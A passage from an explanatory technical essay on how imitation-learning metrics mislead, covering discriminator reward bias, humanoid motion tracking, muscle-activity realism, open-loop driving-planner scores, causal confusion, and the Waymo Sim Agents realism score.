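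The values of D here are invented, but the problem can occur even with an ideal discriminator. Kostrikov and colleagues describe a target that moves from place 1 to place 2 and then to a goal. Their imitator goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again, and then to the goal. The move from 1 to 2 makes up half of the target's steps and half of the imitator's, so an ideal discriminator gives it D = 0.5. The move to the goal makes up half of the target's steps but a quarter of the imitator's, so it gets D = 2/3. Going back earns nothing, because the target never does it. Without discounting, the detour earns 0.69 + 0 + 0.69 + 1.10 = 2.48, compared with 1.79 for the direct route.

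Programs usually assign zero reward to everything after an attempt ends, often without anyone having decided that they should. Kostrikov and colleagues correct this by learning a reward for the end too. They treat the end as a state that the imitator stays in forever, mark it with an extra input, and have the discriminator score it like any other state.

Suppose that each attempt in the table lasts 100 steps, including the time spent in the end state, and that D is 0.5 in that state. Copying the target now gets a total reward of 69.3 under −log(1 − D), while loitering still gets 22.3. Under log D, copying gets −69.3, which is higher than giving up (−73.2) or loitering (−160.9).

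They tested the correction on a simulated robot arm that had to reach for or push a block. The arm failed completely with 600 human demonstrations and the uncorrected reward −log(1 − D), but it learned quickly with the correction.

The bias can also make an imitation method look better than it is. In a standard test called Hopper, a simulated robot earns a bonus for every step it stays up. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed D at 0.5 for every action, so the reward contained no information about the target. The robot still reached about a third of the target's score and did better than behavioural cloning, because any constant positive reward favours staying up.

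Early termination in Peng and colleagues' method benefits from this effect, since a character that falls loses all the positive reward it could still have earned. The style reward in *AMP* is also never negative, which may have encouraged the character to shuffle rather than attempt a risky front flip.

### Discriminators that recognise the scene

A discriminator can also tell the recordings apart by something irrelevant to the behaviour, such as the tracking equipment that Groß and colleagues warned about. Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) produced this failure in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, using simulated robot arms that learned from camera images and 100 human demonstrations per task.

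The researchers used a version of GAIL that ends an attempt once the arm starts doing well. Otherwise, a successful arm looks so much like the demonstrations that the discriminator can learn only irrelevant differences. With this version, the arm lifted a red block well, with a best score of about 165 out of 200. When the researchers added two blocks that had nothing to do with the task, the score fell to about 30.

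The discriminator had memorised the starting positions of the blocks in all 100 demonstrations. It could therefore recognise a demonstration whatever the arm was doing, so lifting the block earned little extra reward.

Żołna and colleagues tested this explanation by starting the arm's attempts with the blocks in positions taken from the demonstrations, and GAIL did much better. They also gave the discriminator 25 demonstrations it hadn't trained on, and it classified them as the arm's attempts.

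Their remedy, TRAIL, uses frames that contain little or no useful behaviour, such as the first 10 frames of every demonstration and attempt. Any difference between the demonstration frames and the attempt frames in this set is probably irrelevant to the task. Whenever the discriminator classifies at least half of these frames correctly, TRAIL reverses the discriminator's training objective on them, which trains it to ignore the difference. With the two extra blocks present, TRAIL scored about 180. It also succeeded when the gripper in the demonstrations was a different colour from the imitator's.

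TRAIL still needed random changes to the images during training, such as to their brightness and cropping. Without them, it scored only about 10 with the extra blocks. It also requires someone to know which frames contain no useful behaviour. These are easy to pick at the start of a lifting task, but a clip of continuous walking may have none.

### Humanoid robots that track people

By 2026, many research groups were training humanoid robots by motion tracking. They adapted recorded human movements to the robot's proportions, trained a controller to track them in simulation, and then ran the controller on the real robot.

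The real body never quite matches the simulated one, so researchers often vary the simulated friction, masses and motor settings during training and add random pushes. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) used this approach on the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, which then performed a dance lasting more than two minutes.

In simulation, counting falls is no longer very useful for comparing controllers, at least for ordinary movements. Every controller in *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?* (2026) completed all 1,024 test motions without falling, so the researchers compared errors in position, angle and speed instead.

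Trackers still fail on some clips. The basic controller in *OneSteer* (2026) failed on 501 of about 7,800 clips. Its wrist error under virtual-reality control was 24.3 cm, and steering the controller's planned movements reduced this to 16.4 cm.

Tracking errors on a real robot can be as low as in simulation. In *Sample, Simulate, Select*, Memmesheimer and Behnke (2026) generated movements from written descriptions and simulated a G1 robot performing them. The real robot then performed 177 clips that had passed their safety checks, and finished every one standing. Across the 134 clips with logs, its average joint error was 0.114 radians, or about 6.5 degrees, compared with 0.115 radians in simulation. *OmniTrack* (2026) also reports similar errors in simulation and on a real robot.

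The robot never left the ground in 15 of the 19 clips in Memmesheimer and Behnke's "ballistic" category, which covers movements such as jumps. The operator marked 21 clips as unstable because the robot wobbled or didn't perform the movement described. The average joint error in the unstable clips was 0.150 radians, compared with 0.108 for the rest, a difference of only about 2.4 degrees. Joint angles don't measure how high the feet are, so a robot can track them fairly closely and still fail to jump.

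The cause isn't clear. Part of the jump may have been lost before the robot moved, when software adapted the human movement to the G1's shorter legs. After this step, a program that matches movements to descriptions could no longer identify any of the ballistic movements. If the reference had already lost the jump, low tracking error would only show that the robot had copied a poor reference.

Maximum pelvis tilt in simulation predicted instability better than simulated joint error did. In a randomly chosen pair of one unstable and one stable clip, the unstable clip had the larger tilt about 94% of the time and the larger joint error 79% of the time.

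Memmesheimer and Behnke also found that a score that predicts falls well overall can be a poor way to choose between similar movements. They generated eight candidate movements for each of 200 descriptions. Taking the first candidate kept the simulated robot upright for 83.5% of descriptions. Simulating all eight and choosing the best raised this to 89.5%.

A score that is easier to compute, based on features such as how far the trunk leans, separated falls from successes 90% of the time across all the movements, but using it to choose among candidates raised the success rate only to 85.0%. Candidates for the same description tend to lean by similar amounts, so the score does little to distinguish them.

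Real robots also differ from simulated ones in ways that a score computed in simulation can't reflect. In trials of a karate chop on a G1 humanoid, *Constrained Whole-Body Tracking for Humanoid Robots* (2026) identifies delays, sensor noise, and errors in the simulated friction and mass distribution. A safety filter that worked in simulation allowed small safety violations on the real robot during fast movements.

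One response is to correct the simulation using data from the real robot. *ASAP* (2025) trains a controller in simulation, aligns the simulated physics with the real physics, then fine-tunes the controller. It reports much lower tracking errors on the G1.

Adjusting a simulator to match a real robot requires useful recordings from that robot. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) adjusts a simulator until its sensor readings have a similar distribution to the real robot's. The researchers tested this on a humanoid called Digit, using a walking controller rather than a motion tracker. The real robot fell backwards and produced no valid examples of walking backwards, and the method couldn't find settings that reproduced these falls in simulation. The researchers warn that the simulator can match the recordings well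 without correcting the difference that causes the falls.

### The same movement from different muscles

A simulated body can match a recorded movement perfectly and still use its muscles differently from the body that was recorded. Suppose holding a knee at some angle takes a net turning force of 20 units. The muscles that straighten the knee could supply 20 while those that bend it stay relaxed, or they could supply 60 while the others oppose them with 40. The knee angle is the same in both cases, but the second takes much more muscle activity and effort, and the tenser leg would respond differently to a push.

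Ahmad, Borden and Tucker (2026), in *Beyond Kinematics*, tested how much this matters by comparing two systems that train muscle-driven bodies to imitate motion capture. Both systems imitated the same 140 seconds of one person walking. The researchers then compared the simulated activity of eight leg muscles with surface *electromyography* (EMG), which measures muscles' electrical activity through the skin.

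In matched two-dimensional models, the systems tracked the joints about equally well, so joint accuracy alone gave little reason to prefer either. Both were fairly accurate at the hips and poor at the ankles. But the correlation between simulated and measured muscle activity was 0.40 for a system built on the simulator HyFyDy and 0.16 for one built on MuJoCo. The typical error was also about half as large with HyFyDy, 0.164 compared with 0.312.

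Ahmad and colleagues attribute HyFyDy's advantage to its more realistic muscles and tendons. MuJoCo treats tendons as rigid, while HyFyDy lets them stretch. But the two systems also differ in learning algorithm, number of muscles and reward. Only the HyFyDy system's reward penalizes strong muscle activity and sudden changes in it. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from the simulator.

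There is some evidence that the penalties matter. In *Massively Parallel Imitation Learning of Mouse Forelimb Musculoskeletal Reaching Dynamics*, Leonardis, Thanawalla and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse forelimb in MuJoCo to copy recorded reaches. Its muscle activity predicted real EMG better when they limited the size of the control signals. Limiting effort helps to pick out the animal's muscle pattern from others that produce the same movement, provided the animal also avoids unnecessary effort.

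Simulated bodies trained to copy movement do reproduce human muscle activity to some extent. *KINESIS* (2025) reports a positive correlation between simulated muscle activity and human EMG during forward walking. The correlation was significantly higher than two other methods achieved with the same muscle models, but still below the human ceiling.

Another option is to include measured muscle activity in the reward. *Scaling Whole-Body Human Musculoskeletal Behavior Emulation for Specificity and Diversity* (2026) does this by penalising the average squared difference between simulated and measured activity in ten EMG channels. This rules out many wrong muscle patterns, but those ten measurements can no longer serve as an independent test of the model.

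## Self-driving planners scored by distance from a human driver's path

A self-driving car's *planner* is the program that decides where the car should go over the next few seconds. Many researchers train planners by behavioural cloning, as Pomerleau trained ALVINN, but their networks output a path instead of a steering direction. They score the planner by how far its path lies from the one a human driver took in the same recording.

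The recordings usually come from nuScenes, a public dataset of 20-second drives. At each test moment, the planner receives sensor data such as camera images and outputs planned positions half a second apart for the next three seconds. Its *displacement error*, or L2 error, is the average straight-line distance in metres between its positions and the human's. Positions that lie 0.2, 0.5 and 1.1 metres from the human's give an error of 0.6 metres.

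This is an open-loop test, so every prediction starts from where the human driver actually was.

### Planning without seeing the road

In 2023, researchers tested a small network called AD-MLP that received only data on the car's own motion, such as its past positions and speed, with no camera images or lidar (laser distance measurements). In the first version of their paper, they reported that its average error was about 30% lower than that of planners with sensors. In the revised version, they lowered this figure to about 20% and acknowledged that planners with sensors had an advantage in collision rate.

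Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, object that AD-MLP's past positions came from the human driver, so they may have revealed something about the path the driver took next. The researchers built a version without past positions, Ego-MLP, which receives only the car's current speed, acceleration and heading, and a command to go left, right or straight on. They compared Ego-MLP with UniAD and VAD, two much larger planners that use cameras to detect traffic and map the road.

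| Planner | Displacement error (m) | Collisions | Road-boundary crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at current speed | 0.83 | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Ego-MLP | 0.35 | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| UniAD, cameras only | 1.03 | 0.77% | 1.93% |
| UniAD, cameras and own motion | 0.46 | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD, cameras only | 1.25 | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| VAD, cameras and own motion | 0.37 | 0.33% | 2.47% |

Driving straight on at the current speed gave a lower displacement error than UniAD or VAD did using only cameras. The two planners came close to Ego-MLP only when they also received data on the car's own motion.

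### Why constant motion is hard to beat

About 74% of the nuScenes data is straight driving. A car on a straight road at 10 metres per second covers 30 metres in three seconds. If the driver holds that speed, a planner that assumes constant speed has no error. If the driver accelerates gently, at 0.3 metres per second squared, the planned position falls behind the car by ½ × 0.3 × t², which is 0.15 metres after one second, 0.6 after two and 1.35 after three. A planner that also uses the car's acceleration removes this error if the acceleration stays constant.

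A camera-only planner has to estimate the car's speed from the images. If its estimate is 5% too high, its path is 1.5 metres too long after three seconds.

Now suppose a child runs into the road and the driver brakes at 6 metres per second squared. The car stops after 8.3 metres, but the constant-speed planner predicts that it will travel 30 metres in three seconds, an error of 21.7 metres. If this happens in one recording out of 1,000, it adds only about 2 centimetres to the average three-second error. A planner that would hit the child but measures its speed exactly can therefore easily score better than one that would stop but measures its speed with a 5% error.

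### Altering the inputs

Li and colleagues tested what VAD relied on by changing its inputs. When they replaced every camera image with a blank one, VAD could no longer detect anything, but its displacement error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. When they kept the original images and halved the speed reading, the error rose to 3.19 metres. A false reading of 100 metres per second raised it to 208 metres.

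The cameras did help VAD avoid collisions, since blank images raised its three-second collision rate from 0.67% to 1.21%, a change the displacement error hardly reflects. When Li and colleagues trained VAD without the car's own motion, it relied on the cameras much more, and blank images raised its displacement error from 1.25 to 4.33 metres. So VAD can learn to plan from images, but on nuScenes it gains little from doing so when it is also given the car's speed.

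Neither displacement error nor collision rate measures whether a path stays on the road, so Li and colleagues added a measure of how often predicted paths cross a road boundary. Ego-MLP crossed boundaries more often than UniAD and VAD, as expected of a planner that can't see the road. The measure also showed a problem with an optional final step in UniAD, which shifts the planned path away from other vehicles. This step cut collisions from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised boundary crossings from 1.72% to 7.83%.

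The new measure, the boundary-crossing rate, can also mislead. When VAD was given a false speed of zero, it planned to stay almost still, and its crossing rate was only 1.23%. The average can also hide opposite changes. When a version of VAD trained without data on its own motion received blank images, its crossing rate roughly doubled in turns, from about 9% to 18%, but fell from about 3% to 2% on straight stretches, where it drove more cautiously. Straight stretches made up 87% of the test, so the overall rate stayed at 3.8%.

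### Causal confusion

Suppose a network learns to brake from recordings of a human driver. The recordings show the windscreen and dashboard, including a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. If the driver brakes for three seconds and the camera records ten frames a second, the light is already on in nearly all 30 braking frames. A network that brakes whenever the light is on therefore predicts the driver's braking in the recordings almost perfectly. On the road, it never starts braking, because the light stays off until the car brakes.

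de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, use this example to explain *causal confusion*, in which an imitator relies on something that accompanies the target's action but doesn't cause it. Extra information can then make an imitator worse. When they added the previous action to the screen of the video game Pong, their imitator predicted unseen recordings better but played worse.

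The same pattern appeared in an earlier driving experiment in the game Grand Theft Auto V. A network that also received the car's past positions had a lower prediction error than one without them (0.834 compared with 0.989), but averaged 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4. The collision counts varied a lot between trials, but the network with past positions also needed more than twice as many interventions.

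The previous action is a common source of this problem. Drivers mostly keep doing what they were doing a moment ago, so repeating the last action predicts the next one very well until the driver has to do something different. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls imitators with this problem copycats.

De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to find out by experiment which inputs matter:

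1. Train one network that can act on any subset of its inputs. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ subsets.
2. Pick a subset, let the network act with it, and record how well it does. Alternatively, ask the target what it would do in the situations where different subsets lead to the most disagreement.
3. Estimate how much each input helps, pick promising subsets more often, and repeat.

This method needs either trials or a target that answers questions, so recordings alone aren't enough. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that needs only the ability to choose the state in which a trial starts. The copycat method works from recordings alone, but only because its designers already know that the previous action is the misleading input.

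The nuScenes results only partly fit this description. A car can't change speed instantly, so any good planner should take its current speed into account. But VAD relies on speed almost to the exclusion of the road, and an open-loop test on mostly straight roads does little to penalize this. According to *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026), planners that go directly from sensor data to a path still face mainly this kind of test.

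### Opposite rankings on nuPlan

nuPlan, a dataset of 1,300 hours of driving in four cities, comes with a simulator, so researchers can test the same planner both ways. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, did this on 1,118 scenarios of 15 seconds each. They gave the planners exact maps and the true positions of other vehicles, so errors in perception played no part.

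*Supplementary Material for Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* describes both scores in detail. Each runs from 0 to 100. The open-loop score compares the planner's predicted position and heading with the human's up to eight seconds ahead, and is zero for a scenario if more than 30% of the predictions miss by too much. The closed-loop score rewards progress, safe distances, comfort and keeping to the speed limit, and is zero for a scenario if the planner collides with a vehicle or leaves the road. In the closed-loop results below, other vehicles react to the planner.

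| Planner | Method | Open-loop | Closed-loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | Small network with own motion and lane centreline | 86 | 54 |
| GC-PGP | Network with a graph of the lanes | 83 | 55 |
| Urban Driver | Network with map and traffic as outlines | 82 | 50 |
| PlanCNN | Network with an overhead picture, without own motion | 64 | 72 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules that simulate 15 options and choose one | 42 | 92 |
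| IDM | Rule for following the car in front | 38 | 77 |

The two rankings are roughly opposite, with a rank correlation of about −0.77 (−1 would be an exact reversal). Six planners are too few to establish a general law, but individual cases show how the rankings can diverge. In one scenario, IDM drove safely but in a different lane from the human, so its open-loop score was low. PDM-Open predicted the human's lane, but once it was driving, its small errors compounded and it left the road.

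Dauner and colleagues also built PDM-Hybrid, a planner that does well on both scores. The simulated car's controller uses only the first two seconds of each eight-second plan, so PDM-Hybrid keeps PDM-Closed's plan for those two seconds and uses a network to adjust the rest to look more like a human's path. The car makes the same manoeuvres as it does with PDM-Closed, but the open-loop score doubles from 42 to 84. An early version of PDM-Hybrid won the 2023 nuPlan competition, which averaged the open-loop score with two closed-loop scores.

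The experiments also qualify the result for AD-MLP, because removing all information about the scene did worsen nuPlan's eight-second predictions. PDM-Open scored 86 with the lane centreline and 72 without it, probably because a car often has to follow a bend over eight seconds. With the centreline, PDM-Open got the highest open-loop score in the comparison, even though it had no information about other vehicles.

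In a version of PDM-Open without the centreline, adding the car's past motion to its current state raised the open-loop score from 69 to 72 but lowered the closed-loop score from 51 to 38, which looks like causal confusion. With the centreline, past motion made almost no difference to either score.

The closed-loop score is also a proxy. PDM-Closed chooses among its 15 options with a formula that closely resembles nuPlan's own, so it scored 92 partly because it was built for the test. Replaying the human's actual drive scored only 80, in part because the simulated car sometimes drifted off the recorded path. PDM-Closed also never changes lane, and 42 may be a fair score for it as an imitation of a human driver. Dauner and colleagues accept that closeness to the human path could help in judging how human-like a planner is, but they recommend measuring it over about two seconds and not using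 it as the main measure of driving.

### Why researchers still use recordings

One advantage of open-loop tests is that they use real images and real traffic, while simulated scenes look different from the road and simulated drivers behave differently from people. Open-loop tests are also fast, since a computer can score thousands of recorded moments in parallel. A closed-loop test in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, takes hours per planner, and the result can vary by about 5 points out of 100 between runs.

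Open-loop error can also be informative when the planners are similar. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites work at Waymo, the self-driving company, that found a regular relationship between open-loop error and closed-loop failures as its researchers scaled up one family of networks. The relationship did not hold between families.

*NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a compromise that keeps the recordings but changes the score. The planner sees a real recorded moment once and commits to a four-second path. A simple simulation moves the car along it while everyone else moves as recorded. The score doesn't measure distance from the human at all:

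score = no collision × on the road × (5 × progress + 5 × safe distance + 2 × comfort) / 12

Each quantity lies between 0 and 1. The first two terms multiply the rest of the score, so driving off the road makes the whole score zero, and good marks elsewhere can't make up for a crash. A safe, comfortable path with 60% of the possible progress scores 10/12, or 0.83. A car that stays put when it could safely go can still score 7/12, or 0.58.

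The researchers also removed recordings in which a constant-motion planner already scored well or the human driver's own path scored badly. This cut the constant-motion planner's score from 79% to 22% and raised the human's from 91% to 95%. It also restored the advantage of planners with sensors, which scored about 84% on the remaining scenes, compared with 65.6% for a network given only its own motion and a navigation command.

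To check the new score, the researchers ran 151 planners in nuPlan's closed-loop simulator. The new score agreed with the closed-loop results better than nuPlan's open-loop score did, for every type of planner they tried. But the new score still can't detect compounding error, because the planner observes the scene only once.

### Testing recovery without a full simulation

Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, add a test of recovery. Before testing any planner, they reconstruct each recorded scene in three dimensions and render what the cameras would have seen from other positions. These are up to 2 metres to either side of where the human was after four seconds, and at various distances along the road. The test then has two stages:

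1. The planner plans from the real recording, and the simulation follows that plan for four seconds.
2. The planner plans again from each of the rendered views. Views close to where its first plan ended count most towards the second score.

The final score is the first-stage score multiplied by the second-stage score. Scoring a scene takes 13 planner runs on average, compared with 80 for an eight-second closed-loop simulation.

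Cao and colleagues compared the method's scores with nuPlan's closed-loop scores for 83 planners. The method's scores accounted for about 80% of the variation in the closed-loop scores (R² = 0.8), compared with 70% for the best single-stage test. Displacement error had almost no correlation with the closed-loop scores.

The two scores agree partly because both reward much the same things, such as progress and avoiding collisions. The 83 planners also received the true positions of vehicles and an exact map, so the comparison didn't test whether the rendered images are good enough. To test that, Cao and colleagues ran a camera-based planner, which scored 62.3 on real images and 61.0 on rendered copies from the same positions. On rendered views from the displaced positions, it scored 44.2. Most of the drop therefore came from the planner being somewhere the human hadn't been, which is what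 the second stage is meant to test.

Wang and colleagues provide a more independent check by comparing NAVSIM scores with results in CARLA. The rank correlation across eight planners was 0.90. For displacement error, they report a correlation of −0.36 across seven planners, although the figures they list give about −0.14. A good error measure would have a negative correlation, since lower error should go with better driving, but with seven planners neither value is distinguishable from zero. UniAD had the lowest displacement error of the seven and the second-worst driving score.

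Eight planners is a small sample, and they differ in sensors and training data. The clearest disagreement between the benchmarks was over SafeDrive, which came third on NAVSIM but fifth in CARLA. Wang and colleagues attribute this to excessive caution. A car that is slightly slow for four seconds loses little on NAVSIM, but over a whole route it may miss a green light, wait, and run out of time. However, SafeDrive made more progress on NAVSIM than two of the planners that overtook it in CARLA. The CARLA scoring in this comparison also left out the penalty for driving slowly, so the cause remains unclear.

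Researchers now optimise planners for the new score too. Hydra-MDP, which won NAVSIM's 2024 competition, learned to predict the parts of the score for many candidate paths and used those predictions to help choose one. At least part of its improvement seems to reflect better driving, since a version of Hydra-MDP also beat UniAD in CARLA, by 60 points to 46, in Wang and colleagues' data.

Cao and colleagues compare their score with results from another simulation, and don't claim that it predicts how a real car will drive. In that simulation, the other vehicles follow the same simple rule as IDM and keep strictly to the middle of their lanes. A planner that copes with such traffic may still fail among human drivers, who cut corners, hesitate and change lanes.

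## Simulated traffic scored for realism

A simulator is a good test of a self-driving car only if its other road users behave like people. Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023) explain in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* why the two easy ways of simulating them are unrealistic. Road users that replay recordings stay on course even when the self-driving car is in their way, so they seem far more aggressive than real people. Vehicles that follow simple rules, such as the IDM vehicles in the nuPlan tests, yield too readily. Developers therefore want simulated road users that cover the range of human behaviour and react to the car.

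In 2023 Waymo opened the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a public competition to build traffic simulators. Researchers now train simulators directly on the challenge's realism score.

### Thirty-two futures for one recording

Each scene comes with a map and 1.1 seconds of recorded movement by up to 128 cars, cyclists and pedestrians. The simulator has to continue the scene for eight seconds, in steps of a tenth of a second, and do so 32 times. People could have done several reasonable things next, so the score doesn't measure distance from the recorded path, as displacement error does. It measures how probable the 32 simulated futures make the recorded one:

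1. Compute features such as speed for every road user at every step, in the simulated futures and in the recording.
2. For each road user and feature, pool the values from all 32 futures and all 80 steps, 2,560 in total, into a histogram.
3. At each step, find the bin that contains the recorded value. The share of simulated values in that bin is the recorded value's likelihood.
4. Take the geometric mean of these likelihoods for each feature.
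5. Add up the features with fixed weights, then average over scenes.

Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues (2026), in *RLFTSim*, give the score for one scene as

score = Σ_d w_d · ( Π_(a,t) P_d,a(k*_d,a,t) )^(1/n)

Here w_d is the weight of feature d, P_d,a(k) is the share of road user a's simulated values that fall in bin k, and k* is the bin that contains the recorded value at step t. The number of scored pairs of road user and step is n. Only the self-driving car and up to eight other selected road users count towards the score. A small constant added to every bin stops one empty bin from reducing a feature's score to zero.

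Suppose a simulated car's speed falls in one bin for 60% of the pooled steps, in a second bin for 30%, and in other bins for the rest. The recorded car spends 40 steps in the first bin and 40 in the second. The likelihood for speed is then √(0.6 × 0.3), or about 0.42. If the simulated speeds were split equally between the two bins, the likelihood would be 0.5, the highest possible value for this recording.

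Pei, Shi and Shen (2025), in *Advancing Multi-Agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, list the weights in the 2025 version:

| Group | Feature | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Motion | Speed, acceleration, turning rate, change in turning rate | 0.05 each |
| Interaction | Collision | 0.25 |
| Interaction | Distance to the nearest road user | 0.10 |
| Interaction | Time to collision at current speeds | 0.10 |
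| Map | Leaving the road | 0.25 |
| Map | Distance to the road edge | 0.05 |
| Map | Running a red light | 0.05 |

In 2023, collisions and leaving the road each counted twice as much as any other feature. Together they now make up half the score. In December 2023, Waymo corrected how it calculated these two features, which raised most scores. The 2025 version added a feature for red lights and measured time to collision only for vehicles.

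These changes make scores from different versions hard to compare. MVTE, the simulator that won the 2023 competition, scored 0.645 on the corrected 2023 version. Ahmadi and colleagues list it at 0.747, using the 2025 weights and assuming a perfect score for red lights.

### How simple simulators score

Montali and colleagues scored several simple simulators on the corrected 2023 version. Wayformer is a network that predicts where road users will go.

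| Simulator | Realism score | Average distance from recorded path (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Random positions | 0.155 | 50.7 |
| Constant velocity | 0.287 | 7.9 |
| Constant velocity with random noise | 0.324 | 7.6 |
| Wayformer, likeliest path, replanning 10 times a second | 0.338 | 6.8 |
| Wayformer, varied paths, replanning 10 times a second | 0.421 | 6.9 |
| Wayformer, likeliest path, replanning twice a second | 0.575 | 2.5 |
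| MVTE | 0.645 | 3.9 |
| The recording itself, repeated 32 times | 0.722 | 0 |

The score ranks the methods in a mostly sensible order, which is a good argument for it. Constant velocity did well on displacement error in the nuScenes tests but ranks near the bottom here. MVTE beats the best Wayformer version, even though MVTE's paths are further from the recorded ones on average. Collision rate alone would be a much worse measure, because traffic that never moves can have no collisions.

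Rule-based traffic scores lower than the best learned simulators. Liang (2025), in *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators*, reports a score of 0.653 for SUMO, a widely used traffic simulator with fewer than 100 adjustable parameters. But when Liang extended the simulations to 60 seconds, SUMO kept its collision and off-road rates low and was more stable than the learned simulators in the comparison. The score covers only eight seconds, so it doesn't measure this longer-term stability.

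The Wayformer results also show a weakness in the competition. The rules require simulated road users to replan from the current scene at every step, so that they can react to one another and to the self-driving car. Wayformer scored much higher when it replanned only twice a second, probably because it had trained on recordings alone and its errors compounded each time it replanned. But a simulated driver that replans every half second can't respond if the car in front brakes in between. The simulator in third place replanned only once every two seconds. Entrants uploaded finished trajectories instead of software, so the organisers had to check compliance by reading each team's report.

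### Why the order of events doesn't count

The histograms pool all 80 steps, so they don't record when anything happened. Montali and colleagues chose this so that a simulated driver would get credit for braking at a slightly different time from the recorded one. If each step had its own histogram, a simulated driver who braked in the same way but a second later would lose marks at every step where the two drivers' speeds differed.

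This is also why the recording itself scores 0.722 rather than 1. If a car's speed changes during the recording, no single histogram can give every recorded speed a likelihood of 1.

As with the fish, histograms can make quite different behaviour look the same. Suppose a car at a junction drives off at once in 70% of the simulated futures and waits for the full eight seconds in the other 30%. Another simulator makes the car drive for 5.6 seconds and then stop for 2.4 seconds in every future. If we count only whether the car is moving, the two histograms are identical, even though the first simulator represents two kinds of driver and the second represents one strange driver. The difference will often show up in the distances to other cars and to the road edge, but the score pools those over time as well.

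### Does the score reward honest uncertainty?

Suppose 70% of drivers at this junction would go and 30% would wait. An accurate simulator should have the car go in 70% of its futures. Whether this also gives it the best expected score depends on the scoring rule.

A *scoring rule* assigns a number to a probability forecast once the outcome is known. It is *proper* if a forecaster can't improve their expected score by stating probabilities other than the true ones. It is *strictly proper* if every forecast other than the true probabilities has a worse expected score.

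The logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome is a strictly proper score. If the simulator gives "go" a probability of q, its expected score is

0.7 ln q + 0.3 ln(1 − q)

which is highest at q = 0.7. The probability itself, without the logarithm, isn't a proper score. Its expected value is

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

which keeps rising until q = 1. The honest forecast has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, while a simulator that always sends the car off expects 0.70.

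Waymo's score lies between these two rules. It averages log-likelihoods over time, then converts the average back into a likelihood before averaging over scenes. If only one step counts, the conversion cancels the logarithm and leaves the improper rule, so a model scores best by assigning all its probability to "go".

With more steps, the best simulated probabilities depend on how closely the steps are linked. If n steps had independent outcomes, each with the same odds, the best simulated probabilities would be proportional to the true ones raised to the power n/(n − 1). For a true probability of 70%, the best simulated probability would be 84% with two steps and 70.2%, almost exactly the true value, with 80 steps.

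But the steps of a drive aren't independent. If the recorded car waits throughout, all 80 steps fall in the "stopped" bin and have the same likelihood. The geometric mean of 80 equal numbers is that number, so the drive gets the same score as a single step, and the expected scores are again 0.58 and 0.70.

How scores are averaged over road users also matters, and published accounts differ on this. Montali and colleagues give a formula for averaging over time but none for averaging over road users. Ahmadi and colleagues take one geometric mean over both. Under that rule, if nine road users each faced an independent 70–30 choice, the best forecast would give the likelier option a probability of about 72%. Putting all the probability on that option would have an expected score of roughly 0.13, compared with 0.55 for forecasting the true 70%, because a single wrong bet lowers the whole product.

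*ECoSim* (2026), a paper on controllable traffic simulation, instead describes averaging over time first and then over road users. If the second step is an ordinary average of likelihoods, the improper rule applies to each road user separately, and putting all the probability on one outcome again scores best. Even with Ahmadi and colleagues' formula, this strategy scores best in a scene where everything depends on one driver's decision.

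The score isn't strictly proper, but it penalizes many kinds of overconfidence. Wayformer's score rose from 0.338 to 0.421 when it drew varied paths instead of repeating the likeliest one, and even a constant-velocity model scored higher with random noise added. However, a simulator can still raise its score by leaving out the less likely of two choices when the choice affects the whole eight seconds.

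This problem especially affects collisions, because each road user either collides or doesn't in each future, which leaves no separate steps to average. Suppose a road user has a 4% chance of colliding. Under the improper rule, a simulation that reproduces this chance has an expected score of 0.92, while one in which the road user never collides has an expected score of 0.96. Several teams in 2023 did add procedures to remove collisions from their simulations. Montali and colleagues warn that this removes rare events that occur in real driving and that a planner also needs to encounter.

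### Collisions that probably never happened

Cornelisse's *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy* tests how the score treats collisions by altering recorded drives. In scenes without recorded collisions, 32 copies of the recording scored 0.82. Adding a collision to every copy cut this to 0.57, a drop equal to the full weight of the collision feature. Adding collisions at every step of a single copy hardly changed the score, because the feature records only whether a collision happened, so a brief touch counts the same as eight seconds of continuous contact.

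The recordings also contain mistakes. In 5,000 randomly chosen training scenes, Cornelisse found collisions in 4.2% of the recorded trajectories and off-road events in 16.3%. Since the dataset covers ordinary driving, she concludes that the collisions are almost certainly labelling errors, such as a box drawn slightly too large around a parked car.

She then scored a policy that copied every recorded movement exactly, but with all collisions and off-road events deleted. It scored 0.72, which would have ranked 35th out of 36 on the leaderboard. The rank is only a rough guide, because she used training scenes and the leaderboard uses test scenes. But the low score follows directly from the rules, which give a simulator that never leaves the road almost nothing for the off-road feature when someone leaves the road in the recording.

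Cornelisse recommends scoring safety separately from realism and taking the timing of events into account. She still credits the score with treating driving as an interaction between road users, and with comparing how people drive instead of requiring an exact copy of one path. Her objection is stronger for planners than for simulated traffic. A planner should never crash, but if simulated drivers never make mistakes, the planner is not tested against people who do. Those mistakes need to be ones that real drivers make, not errors in the labels.

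### Training on the score itself

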